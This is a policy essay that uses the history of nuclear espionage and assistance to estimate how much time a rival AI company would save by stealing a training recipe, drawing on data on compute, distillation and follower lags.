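Hymans extends his argument to foreign assistance, expecting well-managed programs to gain a great deal from it and badly managed ones to gain much less, or even to suffer. His example in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2011) is Yugoslavia, which took part in Atoms for Peace. International cooperation gave Yugoslav scientists a route to jobs in the West, and many left. When Tito ordered a bomb after India's 1974 test, the country no longer had the people to build one.

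Fuhrmann finds this convincing for Yugoslavia but not for other countries. Ten countries with neopatrimonial tendencies have sought nuclear weapons, and he struggles to think of another where foreign training drained the program of its scientists. He thinks Iraq, Libya and Syria would have done better with more trained people. The help Yugoslavia received was also civilian, so the case is weak evidence about countries that received enrichment plants or bomb designs.

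Montgomery tested the idea more widely in a 2013 book chapter, *Stop Helping Me*, using statistical tests on a large number of cases. He measured neopatrimonial rule by combining parts of Polity IV, a data set that scores countries' political institutions. In his reply in McAllister and colleagues, Hymans says Montgomery's results support his own view of foreign assistance over Fuhrmann's.

In his later essay, Montgomery describes several ways help can fail or backfire. Engineers design a machine for the factories and suppliers around them, so it may depend on materials, precision or skills that the recipient lacks. Mistakes are easy to make with complicated equipment and hard to trace. A program organized around one enrichment method can't easily switch to another. A country that never learns to make its own parts has to wait for foreign suppliers. Pakistan's stolen centrifuge plans caused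 several of these problems at once.

Montgomery also observes that the countries that seek assistance are often the least able to use it. This helps explain why assistance has achieved so little, but it weakens the case that assistance does harm. If less capable countries are more likely to seek help, assisted programs will tend to be slow even when the help saves them years. To show that help delayed a country, a researcher has to show that the country would have finished sooner without it.

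Montgomery's measure of neopatrimonial rule deals with part of this problem by letting him compare countries with similar governments, but those countries may still differ in industry, in the number of engineers and in how much they want a bomb. Hymans praises the measure as an advance but would like one that is more direct and less subjective.

This argument still holds if different kinds of help have different effects. Teaching engineers to repair their own machines makes them less dependent on the supplier, but sending them finished parts may not.

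### Export controls, sanctions and changes of pace

Later programs also faced more resistance from abroad. In the mid-1970s, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of sensitive technology. *Curbing Nuclear Latency* (2018) reports that sensitive assistance fell significantly afterward. The restrictions most hurt countries that relied on imports, which were also the most likely to have had help. A simple comparison of programs with and without help can therefore make assistance appear to cause delays that were due to export controls.

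Hymans doubts that controls explain the slowdown. He writes that everyone agrees inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, but the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s. International inspectors and Western intelligence did not discover the scale of Iraq's program until after the 1991 Gulf War. Nextgov reports that Kemp also believes governments rely too much on such controls.

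Even weak controls can cause delay. Pakistan lost its French plutonium plant in 1978 because of American pressure, long before the rules became strict. A country can also lose years looking for parts that it eventually obtains. South Africa started in 1974 and took five years, about as long as the early nuclear powers, which suggests that the effect of controls varied a great deal.

The threat of sanctions may also have changed which countries tried to build nuclear weapons. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions have worked better than they seem to, because a country that expects them to hurt may never start a program. Researchers therefore mostly see sanctions applied to governments that were willing to bear them. If those governments were also more isolated or had weaker industry than the ones that never started a program, later programs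 would have been slower even if sanctions and export controls had not delayed any shipments.

Some delays were deliberate. Koch tried to identify every government decision to speed up a nuclear weapons program. Pakistan decided to speed up in 1975 and 1977, then chose to slow down in 1989. Its leaders thought they already had enough to deter an attack, and they possibly also wanted to reassure the United States. Koch found that governments were more likely to speed up if their nuclear agency was independent, and less likely if civilians had weak control over the military.

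Her result on independent agencies fits Hymans's emphasis on scientists' freedom. But she studied when governments decided to speed up, not when they finished. Pakistan, for example, produced its first weapons-grade uranium six years after its second decision to speed up. Still, her work shows why the total length of a program is a poor measure of technical difficulty, because part of it is time the government chose to take.

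### What would show how much time help saved?

Ideally, researchers would compare countries that were equally capable and determined but received different amounts of help. They will find few such comparisons, because only ten programs in history have succeeded. A more practical approach is to look for cases where help began or ended for reasons unrelated to the recipient's progress.

The Soviet withdrawal from China comes close to a natural experiment, because Khrushchev's reasons had nothing to do with how well the Chinese program was going. Historians could compare the plants that Soviet engineers had nearly finished in 1960 with those they had barely started, and see how much longer the second group took. All the plants had the same government, workforce and industry, so differences between countries would not affect the comparison. The result could still mislead if the Soviets had begun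 with the easiest plants.

Timing single tasks would also help, because the time engineers take to get a centrifuge working does not depend on whether their president later postpones a test. Kemp comes closest to this by comparing Pakistan's centrifuge with the simpler ones that other countries developed themselves. But this comparison does not separate the effect of using someone else's plans from the effect of choosing a harder design.

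A good study would also record when each kind of help arrived, count the earlier years as years without help, and include the programs that failed. Kroenig's model does all of this except separate the kinds of help, and its result is a ratio of yearly chances instead of a number of years. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* uses a mathematical model to explain why governments give technical help to countries that might want a bomb. In the model, help shows the donor how competent the recipient is. The model also assumes that help shortens the time to a weapon, so it can't be used to check whether help saves time or how much.

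None of these studies estimates how many years a particular kind of help saved. The closest thing to an experiment is still the Soviet hydrogen bomb project, where one group knew about a stolen idea and another did not, but the idea was wrong.

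## Which lessons carry over to a stolen AI training recipe?

A rival that steals an AI training recipe is roughly where the Soviet Union was in the summer of 1945. It has a detailed account of something that works but still has to make it. The Soviet Union needed four more years, mostly because it had to find uranium and turn it into plutonium. An AI company doesn't have to do that, so the four-year figure doesn't carry over. But in AI too, stolen information saves time only if it helps with the slowest part of the work, which is different from the slowest part of building a bomb.

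### What a training recipe contains

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pretraining, computers adjust billions of numbers, the model weights, until the model is good at predicting text. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Engineers then work on making the finished model fast and cheap to run.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organization RAND, divides the know-how behind AI models along the same lines. Pretraining know-how includes the model's basic design, methods for cleaning and choosing data, and scaling laws, which predict how much a larger training run will improve the result. Post-training know-how includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further using people's judgments of its answers. Methods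 for running the finished model are not strictly part of the training recipe, but a thief who got into a company's code would probably find them too. The recipe does not include the raw data, the chips or the weights.

A recipe exists as code, internal documents and knowledge in its developers' heads. Some parts take only a few sentences to explain, while a complete training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A short idea can be as valuable as a large system. Experts at a RAND workshop thought an idea like the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Fuchs's warning that plutonium would not work in a gun-type weapon was also short.

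A thief who also gets the records of past experiments learns what the company tried and dropped. Kurchatov valued this kind of information highly because it let his project skip long stretches of work.

### Stealing the recipe or stealing the weights

A thief who takes the weights can run the model at once, given enough chips, and can adapt it to new tasks without doing any research. This is closer to stealing a finished weapon than a blueprint. The weights are the result of training, so they don't contain instructions for training a better model.

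However, comparing weights to a weapon understates their value. A thief can make unlimited copies of weights, which is impossible with a bomb. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Unlike a bomb, a stolen model can also help engineers build its successor. It can write code for them, and they can train their own model on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

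A stolen recipe doesn't give the thief a working model, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. RAND gives the example of a company stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable than any single model. That seems right for a company that can already train large models. A group with few chips would get more from stolen weights, although it could sell a recipe to someone better equipped.

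According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, stealing a finished model avoids the expense of a leading training run, which costs close to $1 billion and uses hardware that export controls aim to keep from American adversaries. It adds that a thief who wants to catch up fully has to steal a company's internal models, because public releases come months later. Stealing the weights of the leader's best model therefore leaves almost no delay, but the thief falls behind again when the leader trains a better one.

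### Who makes the nuclear comparison

Experts and officials regularly compare advanced AI with the birth of nuclear weapons, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nuclear strategy as a precedent for how states should handle AI that is far better than people at almost all mental work. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* argues that the leading AI companies protect their secrets like ordinary startups and should protect them like key defense projects. These comparisons are about how dangerous AI could become and how to guard it, so they could be correct even if a model takes far less time to copy than a bomb.

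*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) looks more closely at how the work was done. Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, accepts only part of the comparison with AI, because AI is not a weapon, no world war is driving its development, and companies may do the work that governments did in the 1940s. He uses the bomb's history for hints about dangers and strategies, but doesn't assume that AI will follow the same course.

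Ord's main lesson about spying is that secrets leak quickly. He thinks even a group as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be "only just behind", and the leader would have almost no time to spend on safety.

The nuclear record supports the claim about leaks but not the claim that a leak puts a rival just behind. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description of the implosion bomb in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it, and still needed four years to build one. Ord himself cites the usual estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. A leak puts a rival just behind only if the rival can use the information quickly, and AI differs from the bomb in several ways that affect how quickly a rival could do so.

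| Feature | First Soviet bomb | Stolen training recipe | Residual delay compared with the nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Uranium and plutonium, which the country had to find and produce | Chips, which a company may already own or be able to buy or rent | Shorter with access to chips; otherwise similar or longer |
| Using the information | Factories had to turn drawings into parts | Code copies exactly but may not suit the thief's chips | Shorter |
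| Learning from mistakes | Months to fix a plant | Often hours or days for a small experiment | Shorter |
| Public knowledge | The general route, from August 1945 | Many of the methods in detail | Shorter, but the theft also saves less |
| Target | A design from 1945 | Models that keep improving | Longer, if the follower has to match the newest model |
| Skilled work | People had to learn by doing it | AI agents can do some of it | Probably shorter |

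### Compute is the new fissile material, up to a point

Compute is the closest match to fissile material. It is physical and expensive, and a team cannot use even a perfect design without enough of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that a recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

But chips have many uses, so a rival AI company probably has some already, and it can move them from one job to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own research, describes how new security restrictions in August 2026 cut the compute going to one class of models by 59 percent in a week. The company's other models took up about 85 percent of the difference. The Soviet Union had no reactors in 1945 that it could have switched to making plutonium, so it had to build them. Each bomb then used up some of the plutonium, whereas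 chips can be reused after a training run.

A rival that already has enough chips could therefore start work on a stolen recipe within days or weeks, and would mostly avoid the long wait that dominated the Soviet schedule.

For a country that export controls have cut off from advanced chips, the residual delay could be as long as the nuclear record suggests or longer. Soviet prospectors found large uranium deposits in East Germany within about a year of Hiroshima. Chips have to be manufactured, and learning to make the most advanced ones is probably harder than anything the Soviet Union had to do for its first bomb.

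Even then, a stolen recipe has an advantage that a stolen bomb design lacked. Better methods reduce the compute a model needs, while Fuchs's description of the bomb did nothing comparable for the plutonium supply. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, per year. A follower whose methods were a year behind would need almost three times as much compute as the leader to get the same result, and the leader's recipe would remove that handicap.

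The factor of 2.8 is an average that includes gains from published methods. A theft adds only the part of the gain that came from secrets, and outsiders can't measure that part.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built models that competed with leading American ones on several tests while using about a tenth of the compute, which RAND's study attributes at least partly to the company's methods. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model. That figure left out earlier research and test runs, and outside analysts estimated that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A company that stole such a recipe could skip many of the test runs, but it would still need chips for the final run, and more of them for research if it wanted to improve on the result.

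How much a stolen recipe can save also depends on whether better methods remain to be found. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay that draws lessons for AI, argues that current training is wasteful. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the number of calculations grows with the square of that size, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as many calculations. The essay predicts that researchers will find a more efficient method. If such a method were kept secret, stealing it would help a thief far more than stealing the many small improvements in an ordinary recipe. If progress comes mainly from building larger computers, a stolen recipe would help less.

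### Code is easier to use than a blueprint

Soviet and British engineers knew their bomb's design but still had to learn to make the parts. Copied software doesn't require this step, because the copy is identical to the original and a computer can run it.

Code is also easier to check than weapons documents. Soviet scientists repeated much of the American work because they did not trust the documents. A company with stolen code can train a small model with it and compare the result with the owner's records. If the two match, the company has good reason to trust the rest of the recipe, although a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

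Data may also be easier to get than uranium was. A thief who has only the recipe knows which data to use and how to prepare it, but still has to collect it. However, Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate on Chinese companies and American AI, includes training datasets among the things that hackers or insiders could take. A spy could not have carried 100 tons of uranium out of America.

The main risk for the thief is that the code won't suit its hardware and tools. A company writes its training software for its own chips, networks and internal tools. A rival with different chips might have to rewrite much of it and would then lose some of the benefit of an exact copy. Pakistan had a similar problem with its stolen centrifuge plans, which called for parts its engineers could not easily make. A software mismatch should take less time to fix, since engineers can change a program without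 building a new factory. But this is inferred from how software works. There seems to be no well-documented case of a company training a leading model from a stolen recipe, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not try to estimate what a given theft would be worth.

### Mistakes cost less time

Faults in the Soviet production reactor could take months to fix, so its engineers learned slowly. An AI researcher can often see within hours or days that a small experiment has failed, change a setting and try again. If tacit knowledge comes from doing the work, AI researchers should acquire it sooner than the reactor's engineers did, because they can try more often.

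According to OpenAI's September report, researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it on a large scale, look for faults during training and add the ideas that worked to a main training run. The number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, although the company had much more compute than the year before.

Running more experiments does not speed up progress proportionally. OpenAI points out that a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. The final training run is also much larger than an experiment, and a fault that appears only at full size could waste weeks of compute. In this respect, the final run is a little more like running a plutonium plant. But repeating a failed run takes less time than rebuilding a plant, and this difference shortens the residual delay. It is unclear by how much, because counts of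 experiments don't measure how long it takes to reproduce a model.

### Much of the method is already public

The Soviet project had public information too, from Hiroshima and the Smyth Report, but AI researchers have published far more, including the transformer and the original papers on learning from human feedback. Some unpublished ideas are also easy to detect. When a company released a model that worked through problems step by step before answering, competitors could see what it was doing and try to build their own.

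A follower in AI therefore starts closer to the leader than the Soviet Union did, which shortens the residual delay. But it also reduces the time a theft saves, because the follower would soon have found many of the secrets on its own. Toner warns against assuming that Chinese progress rests only on theft, since Chinese AI scientists are innovative. As with Soviet physicists, the stronger a rival's researchers are, the better they can use a stolen recipe and the less they need it.

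Capable people can overlook a simple idea for years. According to Ord, the American project went two years without considering the right kind of chain reaction for a uranium bomb, until the British explained it. American and Soviet engineers also gave up on centrifuges during the war. Small teams later made them work with fairly minor changes using existing techniques, and centrifuges became about 50 times as efficient as the other ways of enriching uranium. Ord thinks the wartime teams had settled on a basic design too early. If AI companies also overlook simple ideas, one stolen sentence explaining such an idea could save a rival more time than thousands of lines of code.

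Such a secret loses its value when others discover it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some innovations to give their owner an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Thieves can't easily tell in advance which kind they are stealing.

### The target keeps moving

The Soviet Union took four years to copy a 1945 bomb design, and the copy was still a powerful weapon in 1949, whereas a copy of a four-year-old AI model would be worth very little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and that better methods have contributed roughly another threefold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) by about 15 a year. If those rates continue, a follower that needs a year to carry out a stolen recipe will finish a model with about a fifteenth of the effective compute behind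 the leader's newest one.

This means that one theft cannot keep a rival level with the leader, though it does not change how long the rival takes to match the model whose recipe it stole. The Soviet Union received a steady supply of information over several years, totaling 10,000 typewritten pages by one Soviet estimate. An AI company would need a similar supply, for example from an employee who stays at the leading company, or it would have to develop the next recipe itself.

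Some followers can keep up as the leader develops new weapons. By Ord's dates, the Soviet Union was four years behind the United States with the fission bomb but only one year behind with the intercontinental missile (1960 against 1959). With the hydrogen bomb it was one year behind if its 1953 test counts, or three if the first true hydrogen bomb was the one it tested in 1955. By the time of those tests, it had its own plants and experienced scientists. France had fewer resources and did not close the gap, trailing by 15 years with the fission bomb and 16 with the hydrogen bomb. A stolen recipe should likewise help an established AI company stay near the front, while a newcomer would probably copy one model and then fall behind.

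### Can AI agents replace experienced people?

Whoever steals a training recipe may lack people who have trained a model as large as the one it describes. The Soviet Union similarly lacked people who had built an atomic bomb, and it solved this by giving its scientists time to learn. An AI company can now hand some of the work to AI agents that write code, run it and correct their own mistakes, an option that neither the Soviet Union nor any later nuclear program had.

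OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help between August 1 and October 18. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run a finished model and serve it to users.

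This pattern suits a thief fairly well. Someone has to watch a large training run throughout, and noticing that it is going wrong takes judgment that people usually learn from experience. Efficient code for serving users can wait until the model exists, and a government that wants the model for its own use may not need much of that code. But a 79 percent success rate means that about one task in five fails, and missing a single fault in an expensive run could lose more time than many small successes save.

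Agents are improving quickly. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed alone rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

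OpenAI's September report has more direct evidence that agents can replace advice from experienced colleagues. Several of the company's teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Staff say agents are very good at solving such problems, and attendance fell in 2026. One team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Newcomers to nuclear weapons work had to get such help from people who had done the job before.

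In the November report, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff or 30 percent of its compute to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical, and OpenAI sells such agents, but the answer suggests that its researchers see them as a substitute for many people.

All these results come from inside OpenAI, where experienced people chose the tasks and could intervene. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A thief's staff might not know when to intervene. The thief's agents might also be weaker than the leader's, unless the thief had also stolen the weights or could use the leader's product.

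The recipe could make up for some of this. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents did, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. A good recipe contains most of those decisions, including what to build and in what order. The thief still has to do the coding, testing and monitoring, where agents are more useful. Agents and a stolen recipe may therefore save more time together than either would alone.

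The leader has agents too, so agents also speed up the progress a thief has to match, and they can't supply chips. OpenAI expects that compute may become more important as other obstacles shrink. If agents take over most of the engineering, a thief without enough compute would have to wait for hardware, much as Kurchatov waited for uranium.

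## How long a delay would remain after an AI training recipe was stolen?

In a hypothetical case, an AI company with money, good engineers and experience in training large models would need nine months to match a competitor's new model without help. On the first day, it steals the full training recipe and the records of failed experiments, but not the model weights.

The nuclear record suggests two ways to estimate how much of the nine-month delay would remain. The proportional rule assumes that the theft saves the same share of time as Soviet espionage did, which leaves about 6 to 7 months. The bottleneck rule adds up the time the company would need for the remaining work, which leaves 2.5 to 9 months, depending mainly on whether the company already has enough chips.

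### Applying the Soviet percentages

If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, it removed 20 to 33 percent of the catch-up time. The proportional rule applies that share to the new case:

residual delay = catch-up time without the theft × (1 − share saved)

If the delay without the theft is 9 months, a saving of 20 percent leaves 7.2 months and a saving of one third leaves 6 months. The theft therefore saves between 1.8 and 3 months.

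The main weakness of this calculation is that it uses no information about AI. It assumes that a stolen training recipe would replace the same share of the work as the stolen bomb documents did. A recipe may well replace more, because an AI company with enough chips has no task as slow as producing plutonium and can check stolen code within days.

### Adding up the remaining steps

The bottleneck rule starts with the work a theft can't remove. The company still has to secure enough compute, adapt the stolen code to its own chips, test the recipe on small models, train the full model and fix whatever goes wrong.

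We can estimate how long the main training run takes by dividing the number of calculations it needs by the number the company's chips can do each second. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, speculatively estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a realistic rate for the Nvidia chips that were common in 2024, the run would take about 95 days with 20,000 chips or 48 days with 40,000. Newer models may need more calculations, but the companies that train them also have more and faster chips.

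Securing compute takes no time if the company already has the chips. The high value is based on a possible delay at Z.AI, a Chinese company that had hoped to release its next large model by the end of 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that new American limits on overseas chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. That would be a delay of up to three months, possibly more.

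The figures for the other three steps are guesses.

| Step | Low (months) | High (months) | Difference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing compute | 0 | 3 | 3 | Chips in hand; Z.AI's possible delay |
| Adapting the code | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Trial runs | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Main run | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | Calculated from the GPT-5 estimate |
| Fixing failures | 0 | 1 | 1 | Assumed |
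| Total | 2.5 | 9 | 6.5 | |

The time needed to secure compute affects the total most, followed by the length of the main training run, which also depends on how many chips the company has. Together they account for 4.5 months of the 6.5-month difference between the low and high totals.

If every step takes as long as the table allows, the total is 9 months, and the theft saves no time because the company would have finished in 9 months without it. Most companies would be faster, because their engineers could adapt the code and run small trials on the chips they already have while waiting for the rest. That would cut the high total from 9 months to 7. If the company has all its chips from the start, the total is 2.5 to 6 months.

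The low total is probably too optimistic, since people listing a project's remaining steps tend to leave out problems they haven't met yet. Kurchatov's first schedule allowed about two years for work that took four. If the AI company's plan slipped by the same factor, 2.5 months would become 5.

### Why the two rules disagree

Under the proportional rule, a company that was further behind before the theft also has a longer delay after it. Under the bottleneck rule, the delay hardly depends on how far behind the company was, because the same work remains either way. The table compares the two rules for three companies that all have enough chips. It caps the bottleneck figure at the time the company would have needed without the theft.

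| Catch-up time without the theft (months) | Delay left by the proportional rule | Delay left by the bottleneck rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 to 3.2 | 2.5 to 4 |
| 9 | 6 to 7.2 | 2.5 to 6 |
| 24 | 16 to 19.2 | 2.5 to 6 |

The rules give similar estimates for a company that is close behind, because the theft can't save it much time. For a company two years behind, the estimates differ by at least ten months. Which estimate is more accurate depends on why the company is behind. If it has chips and good engineers but lacks a few important ideas, a stolen recipe could remove most of the gap. If it struggles to run large projects, it will probably also struggle to carry out the recipe, and the bottleneck figures in the table are too low for it.

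Few researchers have published an estimate of how many months stolen AI secrets would save. RAND's study gives yearly growth rates of about fivefold for compute and threefold for better methods, or fifteenfold combined. By a rough calculation, better methods account for about 41 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale (log 3 ÷ log 15).

If the company that is nine months behind trails equally in compute and methods, a recipe that closed the whole gap in methods would save 41 percent of that time, or 3.7 months, leaving a delay of 5.3 months. But a theft adds only the methods that are still secret. If these make up half of the gain, the theft would save about 1.8 months and leave a delay of 7.2 months.

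These savings of about 20 to 41 percent are close to the Soviet percentages, but I would not read much into that. The 41 percent comes from two rough growth rates, and the half is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the company can use the stolen methods at once and that they work as well on its chips as on the owner's. The calculation does show that a saving similar to the Soviet one is possible in AI for a different reason, which is that a company can be behind in chips as well as in ideas.

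The proportional rule is more useful when outsiders know little about a rival's chips and staff, or when the rival is behind in everything. It is also a check on plans that assume nothing will go wrong. The bottleneck rule works better when outsiders know roughly how many chips a rival has and have seen it train models of similar size. The company in the example has trained such models, and if it also has the chips it needs, I expect a delay of three to six months. If it has to wait for chips, the delay could be as long as the proportional rule suggests.

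### How far behind followers are now

By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese or open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the leading American ones. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now mostly Chinese. The company with the nine-month delay is therefore slightly slower than a typical follower.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

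The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Digital Today reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The British government's AI Security Institute measured only how well models carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed.

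| Measured by | What it compared | Period | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model and best model overall | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading models | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models on cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |

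Other sources say that the gap has almost disappeared. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in some coding tests. Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the model had reset the AI race overnight.

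A small difference in scores can still mean a lag of several months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American research group SCSP, puts Kimi K3 at 158 on Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. Epoch found that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate five points is a little over four months of progress.

The gap also depends on the task. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most serious kind of attack gives the attacker control of the target. The best models achieved this in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. A company can therefore match a leader on general tests and still be well behind on a capability that a government cares about.

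The true gap may be larger than these figures suggest. Epoch's researchers note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers train them to do well on public ones. Leading companies also sometimes withhold their best models, so the comparison omits them.

None of these lags measures how much time a theft would save. They run from one model's release to another's, while catch-up time starts when the follower decides to build the model. They also reflect any help the followers have already had. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into those that Chinese companies developed themselves and those that came from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, copied model outputs, espionage and scientists returning home. Without these channels, the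 lag would presumably be longer, but nobody knows by how much.

The lags are still useful for checking the example, because a theft can't save a company more time than the company would have needed to catch up alone. A follower four months behind can save at most four months, minus the time it spends adapting the code and training the model. Under the proportional rule, followers four to eight months behind would still face a delay of about 2.7 to 6.4 months. The bottleneck rule gives nearly the same range for followers that have chips.

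### How quickly others caught up with o1

The spread of reasoning models is a good example of catching up with no known theft of a recipe. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on January 20, 2025, just over four months later.

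How fast DeepSeek caught up depends on which OpenAI model we compare R1 with. Epoch AI scores o1-mini at 136.6, R1 at 139.3, and the full o1, which OpenAI released on December 17, at 142.7. Epoch has revised its index over time, so scores from different tables are only roughly comparable. R1 scored higher than o1-mini but about three points below o1, which is about three months of progress at 14 points a year. In July 2025, seven months after o1's release, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that scored 145.3.

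DeepSeek was already training V3, the general model on which it built R1, when OpenAI released its reasoning model in September. Epoch estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, which suggests that adding reasoning took only about a fifth more compute. A method that required a much larger training run would have been harder to copy so quickly. DeepSeek may also have been working on reasoning before OpenAI's release, in which case catching up took it longer than four months.

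OpenAI's release showed competitors that the approach worked, just as Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb did. A recipe stolen after the release could have saved DeepSeek four months at most, and probably less because DeepSeek would still have had to train the model. A theft a year earlier might have saved much more time, since DeepSeek could have started before the public knew that such a model was possible. Training secrets therefore probably save a competitor the most time if they are stolen before their owner releases a model that uses them.

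### Known cases of copying

The best-documented form of copying in AI is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to do it with theirs.

According to SCSP, Anthropic says four Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributes more than 28 million of the exchanges to Alibaba and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these allegations. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar accusation from an American official, who said that Moonshot had distilled American models and used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3.

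Distillation can start soon after a release. MiniMax, another of the four companies, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day. But distillation gives the follower only examples of what the model can do, and the follower still has to work out how to train one that does the same. Some abilities may be harder to copy this way than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at cyberattacks than at other tasks.

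SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances of their own, and says test results cannot separate these from the effects of distillation. Counting exchanges doesn't separate them either. DeepSeek's R1 came close to the leading American models, yet Anthropic attributes far fewer exchanges to DeepSeek than to Alibaba. The two counts cover different periods, however.

In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. The files concerned the equipment for training models, and nobody has shown that they helped a competitor build a better model. The case proves that an insider can take valuable files, but not how much time they save.

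### What it costs to lose chips or information

In November 2026, Chinese companies began to lose access to both information and chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation and a new US rule restricted the use of advanced American chips in overseas data centers. The effects give a rough idea of which loss is worse.

The Business Times reports that Moonshot normally leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter said the company expected that gap to grow to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot would still have its engineers, its code and what it had learned from earlier models, so the extra delay would come from the shortage of chips. The company had good reason to worry about losing computing, since Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, wrote in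 July that Moonshot's next model would be much larger than Kimi K3.

Z.AI has had both problems with GLM-5.5. It had planned to release the model in November, and one source said it missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation. If Z.AI could have finished by the end of the year without the new chip restrictions, the safeguards account for part of a delay of about a month. The chip restrictions could add up to three more months, or longer.

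This evidence is thin because it comes from unnamed people and the delays from the chip restrictions were still forecasts. The companies also have a reason to exaggerate the harm if they hope to get the restrictions lifted. Losing access to a competitor's answers is a smaller loss than never having its recipe, so Z.AI's experience may understate what a full recipe is worth.

A company that loses legal access to chips may also get them in other ways. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Z.AI reports that a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), match models about three or four times as large. A stolen recipe with such an improvement would be more useful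 to a company short of chips than to one with plenty.

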